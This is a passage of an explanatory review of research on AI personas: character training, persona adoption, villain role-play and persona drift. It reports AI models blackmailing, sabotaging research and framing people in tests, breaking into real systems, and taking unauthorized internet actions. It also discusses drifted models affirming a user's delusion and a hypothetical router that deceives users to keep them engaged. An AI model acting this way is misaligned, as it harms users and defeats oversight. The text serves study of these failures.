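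Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents into conversations, in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the same information. The documents taught the content of the constitution better than the conversations did, but had only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about values. The researchers think that models acquire most of their knowledge from documents in pre-training, and that a model trained on confident answers to unfamiliar questions may learn that its character makes things up.

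The trained models also answered "What does Claude think?" measurably differently from "What do you think?", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model. A model can evidently learn a lot about a character without fully speaking as that character, so a provider would need to check more than whether the model can recite Hobday's biography.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also compared several ways of training a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4, to behave better in such dilemmas. They averaged results over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22% of trials.

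The researchers first wrote about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on replies in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new replies in which the assistant acted the same way but also discussed the ethics of the situation. To get these replies, they instructed the model to think carefully, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and they removed these instructions before training. Training on the new replies lowered the rate to 3%.

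In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and nothing to gain. In one example, somebody who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold because that choice belongs to the people responsible for the grid, but it suggests allowing quick automatic action only where it would be easy to reverse.

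| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of test-like data with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better in a broader automated audit. The audit result matters more, because a low test score is weak evidence about a model trained on close copies of the test.

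As the last step in producing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, training on the advice left misbehaviour at 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

The odds calculation helps to explain why reasons and advice worked. One possible character has sound principles, while another merely avoids blackmail when the situation looks like a test. Both refuse to blackmail in a test-like scenario, so thousands of such examples barely favour one over the other. A thoughtful answer about a power grid is much more typical of the first character. This is an interpretation, but it is close to Kutasov and colleagues' hypothesis that the advice teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

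One of their smaller results also fits. They placed an instruction to be ruthless before replies in which the assistant behaved very well. Such an instruction normally makes the model behave worse, but training on these examples made it behave better. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, since good conduct counts for more when the prompt encourages the opposite. A creator who wants a reliably kind character might therefore include training examples in which someone goads the character to be cruel and he stays kind.

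### Why so much training still fails to carry over

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey belongs to the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models. Over the previous year, the team had put a lot of work into investigating unwanted behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions.

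His statement and the May experiments come from the same company, and they are compatible because he qualifies his claim with "often." Kutasov and colleagues report a clear case of the failure Lindsey describes. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The experiments therefore show that some training spreads well, but that the most obvious kind, training on scenarios similar to the tests, does not.

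The two also draw on different evidence. Kutasov and colleagues used three kinds of dilemma and an audit to test models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They warn that a model that scores zero on these tests may still behave harmfully elsewhere. Lindsey's team investigates newer models after something has gone wrong, so it sees situations that no test covered, but it also sees more failures than a random sample of conversations would contain.

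In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet. The evaluators had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behavior to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every commercial model since Opus 4.5. If Mythos 5 had the same training, good reasoning about blackmail did not carry over reliably to an agent focused on a hacking exercise.

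Later training may be part of the cause. The benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning in the May experiments, but that training used situations designed to make the model less harmful. Providers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at coding and other long tasks, where a badly designed reward can reinforce cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat under such a reward. They also found that varying the training prompts by adding descriptions of software tools made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, although none of the tasks required the tools.

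Other work from 2026 is more encouraging about faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, one problem at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A remedy for deception probably carries over to new tests more easily than general good character carries over to situations nobody foresaw. For that harder problem, Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) supports teaching a model the content of its specification before alignment training, because the training then generalizes better.

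*Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a research-sabotage test when the AI agent, normally called Claude, was given other names picked at random. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name the model detaches from the character that safety training shaped and falls back on what pre-training taught it to expect from AIs in stories. The result comes from one test of an older model, and the rate of misbehavior was high even under the name Claude. Still, testing a model only as the Assistant doesn't show how it will behave as a named character such as Len Hobday.

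## How much of the behaviour comes from the character and how much from the model?

A character can change what a model calls itself, how it speaks and what it chooses to do, but it doesn't always change all three. Suppose the boat owner tells Len Hobday, the old engineer, that she plans to fit a gas heater herself to save money. The model can answer under his name and in his short sentences, but give the same advice the Assistant would have given. She would probably credit the advice to Hobday. To find out whether she is right, researchers change either the character or the model and keep the other the same.

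### One villain made in four ways

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a test that scores a model's claimed identity separately from its choices. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B play Lord Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie. Each version of each character answered 30 test items, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies against a written guide.

The main results are two scores from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model claims to be the character and keeps doing so when asked to step out of any role. Value drift measures how far the character moves the model towards harmful advice and opinions, and includes one further item on whether the character explains away knowledge it could not have. Because value drift mostly measures movement towards harm, Curie's drift score was near zero even when a model adopted her fully. A low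 score therefore doesn't mean the character left the model's choices unchanged.

The researchers made GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in four ways, two of which used fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples.

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that a special tag switches on | 0.59 | 0.09 |
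| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When Berczi and colleagues asked for advice on suppressing the press, the version built from examples refused and the other three gave some. The researchers were surprised that the system prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every identity measure.

Three other prompts that told the model to stay in character produced similar scores. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort", adoption was still 0.85 but value drift fell to 0.18. The name was enough to make the model speak as Voldemort, but his values affected its advice mainly when the prompt told it to answer everything as he would. A creator who wants Hobday's outlook to affect his advice should probably include a similar instruction.

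The choice of model mattered even more. With the same system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for adoption and Llama 3.3 scored 0.96. Claude rarely refused to answer questions about who it was, but it more often answered as the Assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character training and safety training cause this resistance, but they did not test this.

Spiral, a persona that a short prompt brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for adoption but refused all 40 harmful requests, sometimes in its own peculiar voice. No version of any character showed the opposite pattern of high value drift and low adoption.

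Most of these scores rest on only eight samples per item, although the four in the table used 32. The error estimates also omit variation between training runs. Question wording could change a score sharply, as with one item that scored 0.80 for the tag-activated Voldemort with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. The researchers switched to open questions for their main results. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 regrade the four versions in the table, and it ranked them in the same order.

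### Why another study found prompts brittle

A reader of the Personascope results objected that *Open Character Training* (Maiya et al.) had found a large gap between prompted and trained characters, and wondered whether bigger models follow system prompts better. Model size may be part of the explanation, since *Open Character Training* tested models of up to about 8 billion parameters, while Llama 3.3 has 70 billion.

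The characters also differed. Maiya and colleagues used temperaments such as "nonchalant", whereas Voldemort, like Batman, is so famous that a short prompt only has to identify him.

The tests measured different things too. Maiya and colleagues told models to stop role-playing, then used a classifier to detect the persona in their answers to ordinary prompts. Personascope asks the model directly who it is. A model could pass that test and still lose the character's manner when answering a question about, say, a water pump. Maiya and colleagues also trained their characters in two long stages, while Personascope used narrow fine-tuning, so its prompt had weaker training to overcome.

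Neither study ran the other's test on its own models, so it is still unclear why they disagree. But their results don't directly conflict, because a short prompt can establish a famous character in a large, permissive model while a similar prompt can fail to hold an unfamiliar temperament in a small one. Hobday falls between a famous character and an unfamiliar temperament, because he has a life story but is not well known.

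### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Han and colleagues tested an agreeable persona that described itself as agreeable in a questionnaire but gave in to users no more reliably than the model did without the persona. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control had higher questionnaire scores than the default but took about as many risks in a card game where each extra card could bring a reward or a penalty. Three different ways of writing the persona gave much the same result.

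The mismatch also appears without a special persona. Across 12 post-trained models, only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all links ran in that direction.

Human questionnaires may not suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing needlessly or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered consistently, but when 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended writing, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the self-reports. The main exception was verbosity, with a correlation of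 0.40.

On one trait, responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). This is a reason to be cautious about the many persona studies, including Personascope, that use a model as judge.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that model judges often overrate fluent, helpful replies that are out of character. Judges did better when they separately assessed how the reply frames the task, its stance towards the other person, and its linguistic style. On a set of plausible but subtly wrong replies, this raised a Qwen judge's score on a strict accuracy measure from 36.5% to 68.2%. GPT-5.4, giving a single overall verdict, scored 44.6%.

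### Removing the persona at each decision

A more direct way to measure a character's effect is to remove the character when the model chooses an action. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) did this with 40 stories, half of them English short stories and half Chinese drama scripts. The researchers stopped each story 50 to 70% of the way through and wrote a card for every main character with traits, relationships, goals, private knowledge and memories. One model then played all the main characters, and other models worked out the consequences of each action, but nothing steered the plot. They repeated this with six models.

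The replayed stories tended to stall. In the originals, 39 of 40 authors resolved the central conflict, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, someone offers a secretary a deal that would save her cousin. The author has her accept, but under all six models she had neither accepted nor refused by the end.

To find out why, the researchers examined 3,846 decision points, which are moments when a character makes a choice with consequences. A judge model placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by force, threat, theft or deception. For each decision point $d$, the study records:

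- $I_d$, the steps that the character's card supports. The judge decides this without seeing what the character did.
- $y_d$, the step the character took.
- $y_d^0$, the step the same model takes when the researchers remove the card but keep the character's name, location, factual memories and story so far. This is the model's default choice.

Two measures follow:

$$\text{adherence} = P(y_d \in I_d) \qquad \text{efficacy} = P(y_d \in I_d \text{ and } y_d^0 \neq y_d)$$

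Adherence is how often the character acts as the card requires. Efficacy is how often it both does so and departs from the default choice.

Suppose a boatyard bills Hobday for work it never did, and his character card specifies open opposition. If he opposes the bill and the model without the card does too, he has adhered to the card, but the card made no measurable difference. If he opposes the bill and the model without the card only presses for an explanation, the card changed the outcome. If both only press for an explanation, Hobday has followed the model's default behaviour instead of his card.

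The table covers the 2,824 decision points of characters who had passed an interview about their own card. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Choices that fit the card | Default already fits the card | Card changes the choice | Default overrides the card | Card's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 74 | 17 | 6 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83 | 73 | 16 | 9 | 59 |
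| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83 | 81 | 7 | 11 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86 | 74 | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80 | 72 | 16 | 11 | 54 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84 | 74 | 16 | 8 | 60 |

With GPT-5.5, 86 of every 100 choices fitted the card, but in 69 of those the model made the same choice without it. In 26 of every 100, the model's default choice did not fit the card. The character followed the card in 17 of these, the default in six, and neither in three. High adherence therefore mostly reflects how often a character's wishes coincide with the model's habits.

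When the model's default differs from what the character card requires, the default is more often the cautious one. It was weaker than the card required at about one decision in six and stronger at about one in ten. Characters fell short 3% of the time when the card called for pressing and 20% of the time when it called for crossing a line. Since they still crossed the line in the other 80% of cases, the model seems to hold them back somewhat rather than stop them, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as setting a ceiling. GPT-5.5 was the most restrained, crossing the line in 64% of the cases where the card called for it.

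Characters' interview scores did not predict their efficacy. At five points in each story, the researchers asked every character nine questions about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, but the correlation between a character's trait score and its efficacy ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model. One character, Isolde, has a card that puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits, but she backed down at a decision that called for force, as did the model without her card.

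A model can do well in an interview by restating its character card, but in a scene the card is only one influence on the next action. The measurements probably also weaken the correlation, because most interview scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict from. A character can also score 100 and have no efficacy if its card asks for what the model would do anyway.

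The study probably underestimates how much the cards affect behaviour. Removing a card leaves the story so far in place, and the model wrote that story with the card. Without their cards, characters still crossed a line at 66% of the points where the card called for it, perhaps because earlier scenes had committed them to that course. When GPT-5.5 played all 40 stories with no cards from the start, the plots were even quieter and less resolved. The study also ran only one replay for each story and model, and the models that ran the story world may have been cautious too.

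### Two characters on the same system

Advice is closer to what most users ask of a character. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built 17 characters with the same model, tools, memory settings and chat interface, so that only the written description differed. They compared two in detail, a sceptical character that used humour to resist exploitation and a warm, earnest one.

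When asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, both advised finding out whether she wanted feedback or reassurance, starting with what works, and giving specific notes. When asked about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested almost the same words for it. Only the sceptic distinguished a careless coworker from a malicious one and advised keeping evidence before going to a manager. The main advice seems to have come from the model, while the character added precautions that suited its outlook.

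Each character answered each question only once, and all the questions came in one long conversation. The characters often noticed that someone was testing them, and the sceptic speculated about why. The comparison therefore illustrates the pattern in the *ANIMASK* results but is not independent proof of it.

An assigned role can still change how a model carries out a task. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares real requests in which users gave a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, with versions that omit the role but keep the same task and formatting rules. A simulated user continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, when the role was present.

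| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Strict instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

In one example, a user asked for Python code to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model gave a standard prediction method. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer addressed the rarity of sepsis in the data and included a warning that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing on either measure of expertise, so a role does not deepen answers in every model.

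The loss in instruction-following is the more reliable result, because software checked whether the models followed each rule, such as an exact number of sentences or a banned word. All eight models in the study got worse at this. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its format. If the boat owner asks Hobday for a repair procedure in exactly eight sentences, she may be less likely to get eight than if she had asked the Assistant.

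Models given a role also tended to include more unsupported specifics in their answers, especially statistics and the names of people or institutions. The difference disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, so it seems to arise because role-playing models write more. All 17 characters answered simple factual questions correctly. A character may therefore get well-known facts right and still add invented details to a long answer.

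### Villains who are too nice

Villains test the model's habits more severely, because those habits conflict with almost everything about a villain. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 versions of leading models play 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model started each portrayal at five points, subtracted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character, and gave a small bonus for longer dialogue.

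| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

The largest drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so selfishness was apparently enough to cause problems, even without malice. Letting a model reason before it answered did not help.

The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. For a scene in which two manipulative rulers test each other for weaknesses, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving, while Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of smiles and provocations. GLM-4.6 had the best villain score, 2.96, although several models ranked above it for general conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top for conversation but only 16th for villains.

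Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after it. Their figures also complicate the explanation, because judges penalized loyal paragons more heavily (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), so some admirable traits are hard to play too.

These findings are more consistent with the *ANIMASK* results than they first appear, because *ANIMASK* counts force, threats and deception all as crossing a line. A villain who shouts when he should deceive would still score as having followed his card. Together, the two studies suggest that models often write villains who do wrong, but do it crudely.

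A villain can be convincing without being dangerous. A mystery writer wants a killer who lies well to the detective, not one who gives readers practical advice on killing. The value-drift items in Personascope measure something closer to the second behaviour. A provider that wants to allow the lying but prevent the advice has to train the model to tell fiction from a real request.

### What persists from each stage of training

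Some of what a model retains when it plays a character comes from pre-training and some from post-training. Knowledge comes mostly from pre-training. A character who should not know something often knows it anyway, as with the six-year-old who could give the melting point of iron. The fine-tuned Voldemort kept the model's knowledge of a modern programming language but explained it in character. When Berczi and colleagues asked how he had learned the language, he insisted that he must have mastered it on his travels.

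Stereotypes probably have the same origin, since they are common in the text that models learn from. Models tend to use them to fill in whatever a description leaves open, like the wine and cheese of guive's half-French character. Brennan and Cheong found a worse case when they moved a research tool with six personas to new software. Three of the personas had been replaced by three that nobody had specified. An AI assistant in the software had apparently written the new ones, and several paired an ethnically coded name with a stereotyped role.

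Such associations can be very stable. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models a test of implicit bias, which measures how readily they link social groups with good or bad qualities. The results were almost identical across conversations, while the models' tendency to give in to users was not stable at all. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias then gave more stereotyped answers. The researchers attribute the stable bias to training but did not separate the two stages.

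Politeness, refusals and habits of advice come mainly from post-training. When Han and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions, the post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less anxious. These are self-reports, but there is also behavioural evidence. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, either a harmless probability problem for heads or a request to help poison a city's water for tails. They then had the model continue the *user's* text from the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave each outcome about an even chance.

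The preference came from post-training, and it influenced text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Refusals also occur in such text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening lines of a document on making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant, it always changed the subject. If the Assistant's preferences affect a user's coin toss, they can presumably affect Hobday too.

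It isn't always clear whether a behaviour comes from the character or the model. *ANIMASK* removes the character's card but leaves a post-trained model, so it can't show which stage of training made the characters cautious. Running the same decisions on base models would help. The source of a behaviour matters to a creator because it affects who can change it. The creator can write the life story Hobday lacks, but perhaps only the provider can train away his habit of softening bad news.

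### Does the persona account for all of the model's agency?

In these experiments, something other than the written character keeps affecting what the character does. It could be the Assistant, which is itself a persona, or something in the network that is not a persona. Marks and colleagues frame this dispute in terms of agency, which they define as having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them.

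One position compares the network to an operating system, or to a simulation with people inside it. The network predicts what a character would do, and every goal belongs to a character. Post-training may add simple filters, for example against sexual content, but no new agent. One argument for this view is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already had. Another is that pre-training has already taught the network to model many kinds of people with goals, so adapting one of them meets the post-training objective more easily than building a new agent from nothing.

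The opposing view is that the network has goals of its own, plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them, and might stop in an unfamiliar situation. Its proponents compare the network to a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing the Assistant as a mask. One argument for this view is that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. As providers do more reinforcement learning on language models, something similar has more opportunity to develop.

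An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks. Suppose a provider trains a companion app to keep people talking. The network might learn to make Hobday warmer whenever the boat owner seems about to leave, and gruff again once she is interested. The system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to keep her there, even though no version of Hobday does, so studying his personality would not reveal this.

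A router could produce deception without a dishonest persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play someone who lies about them, or whenever the subject comes up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly says they don't know.

The coin toss counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view, because pure text prediction gives no reason to expect a preference for heads. Defenders of that view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, while someone who believes in the shoggoth can reply that the network itself has acquired the preference. The caution in *ANIMASK* also fits both readings. Studies of the network's internals find that post-training creates some new features, many of them related to refusals and to questions about emotions,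 though in one study the new features made up less than 1% of all features. It is unknown whether they extend the Assistant or belong to something else.

If the persona accounts for all of a model's behaviour, a provider can make the model safe by giving the Assistant good intentions. Otherwise, the system could do harm even if the Assistant means well. Marks and colleagues are unsure which is true. They did not find that personas became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when providers greatly increased post-training, but they think it plausible that this will change.

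## Why does a character slip during a conversation?

Len Hobday may start a conversation as a blunt engineer from Hull and, an hour later, offer the boat owner "several options to consider". Researchers use the term "persona drift" for movement away from the intended persona during a conversation, including when a model with no character to play stops behaving like the Assistant and takes on another persona. Hobday's creator worries about losing the character, but providers worry more about drift away from the Assistant, because they did most of their safety training on it. A remedy for one kind of drift can make the other worse, since anything that holds a model close to the Assistant may also pull Hobday towards it.

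### From the character back to the Assistant

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, in conversations of more than 100 rounds, each consisting of one user message and one reply. The user interviewed the character about itself in half of the conversations and made ordinary requests in the other half, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

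The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and added the same test questions after each cut. This let them compare answers at different points without the questions affecting the rest of the conversation.

The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted practical help. Their knowledge, style and consistency all got worse, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved from the character's traits towards the model's default ones. By the last round, software that looks for distinctive groups of words found 41% fewer differences between replies in character and default replies. The models were therefore returning to the Assistant rather than becoming erratic. The length limit wasn't the cause, because even the longest conversations filled no more than about three-quarters of it.

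A character can become safer as it fades. When Gemma 3 27B began playing Lestat, it answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. Larger models faded less, but none avoided it. Very few people talk to a general chatbot for 100 rounds, so most would see only the start of this decline. People who return to the same companion for months may see more.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model falls back to the Assistant so easily. They used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B's internal activity when it spoke as the Assistant and when it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. Features linked to the Assistant's traits stayed active in all four roles. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every speaker, including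 Poppy. Each role added its own tone and subject matter, along with a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Without this state, the model sounds like an assistant describing a character. Characters in stories the model narrated mostly lacked the Assistant's features.

On this account, Hobday is the Assistant with additions, and he slips when the additions weaken. The evidence comes from four simple roles in a small model, with a check on Llama-3.1-8B.

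### A direction that points towards the Assistant

To study the second kind of drift, researchers needed to measure how far a model is from its default persona. *The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, provides a measure for the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They collected replies in each role much as for persona vectors, with five system prompts per role and 240 questions, and averaged the activations to get a vector for the role. Subtracting the average of these role vectors from the model's average activation in its default state gives the axis:

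$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average for the default state, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $n$ is the number of roles the model fully played. A reply's projection onto $v$ shows how much it resembles the Assistant's replies.

The researchers then found that the direction along which the role vectors differed most was close to the same axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits were at the other. The arrangement of roles was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

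Activation steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

A similar axis exists before post-training. The researchers ran text from the post-trained Gemma through its base model and found almost the same main directions. They also steered two base models along the axis taken from the post-trained versions, then had them complete sentences beginning "My job is to". The completions described more supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and fewer religious callings. Anthropic's summary suggests that the Assistant may inherit traits from human roles like therapist and consultant.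 The similar directions are weaker evidence than the completions, because both versions of Gemma read the same text.

### Which conversations move the Assistant?

The researchers next simulated conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. The models under test had no system prompt, so they started as the Assistant.

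Coding and writing conversations kept all three models near the Assistant, while conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness moved them much further away. The researchers also grouped user messages by meaning and found that requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant. The model moved away when users revealed something painful, pressed it to describe its own experience or asked for writing in a distinctive voice.

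A practical question like the boat owner's about her pump would keep an ordinary chatbot in its default persona, but it pulls a chatbot playing Hobday out of character. In one test, a user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. Qwen moved far from the Assistant and gave unethical advice. Questions about its background moved it further away, while requests for explanations brought it back. After enough such requests, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials. This fits the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that characters faded faster in practical conversations, although their study did not measure positions on the axis.

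Drift away from the Assistant can have serious consequences. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user later mentioned that their family was worried, it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

The researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm more generally by giving Qwen a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models. But a character can be very unlike the Assistant without being dangerous. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

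### The latest message or the whole conversation?

How far each reply drifts from the character might depend mostly on the latest message, or small shifts might add up as the conversation gets longer.

*The Assistant Axis* compares these explanations by converting 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then uses these lists to predict the position of the model's next reply and how far that reply moved from the previous one. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by $R^2$), but only about 10% of the variation in movement.

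An invented example shows why the two results can differ so much. Suppose that, whatever came before, a question about a pump puts the reply at 8 on the axis and a message about loneliness puts it at 3. Someone who sees only the message about loneliness can predict the reply's position but not its movement from the previous reply, which is −5 if the previous message was about the pump and 0 if it was also about loneliness.

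The results look more like the first case than like drift that builds up. If each message about loneliness moved the model one point further from the Assistant, the message would predict the movement, and the position would depend on how many such messages came before.

Two things weaken this conclusion. The messages covered four very different subjects, so part of the 53% to 77% may only reflect that the model's position differs between talking about grief and fixing code. The simulated user also wrote each message in response to the conversation so far. A lonely user may confide more because the last reply was intimate, which makes the next reply more intimate. Drift would then build up through the exchange even if the model's position depended only on the latest message.

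The older explanation is that the instructions lose influence. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check the answer, such as by estimating the probability that it was in French. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions noticeably less within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it had never seen.

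Li and colleagues suspected that characters slip because of attention, the mechanism by which a model gives different weights to earlier tokens as it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the average weight per token falls as the conversation gets longer. If every token got equal weight, a 200-token character definition would get 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 5% in a 4,000-token one.

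In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the researchers found that the real share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply between turns. They note that this shows only that attention and obedience decline together. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the system prompt, and it balanced obedience and general performance better than repeating the prompt before every message. That result supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

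If drift mainly builds up over a conversation, it should be worst in very long sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding-agent sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied each session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. A model was more likely to name Python after real work, and more likely to say it had no preferences after filler.

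The difference was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Text from shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the details of a session mattered little. In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 shifted by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted at all.

This qualifies the finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant. But the two studies measure different things, because Ding and colleagues score the wording of replies and count a stated preference as drift. When asked what they were, the models still answered correctly. The size of the effect also depended on the judge. In the study of all 57 sessions, the average verdict of two judge models was indistinguishable from no drift.

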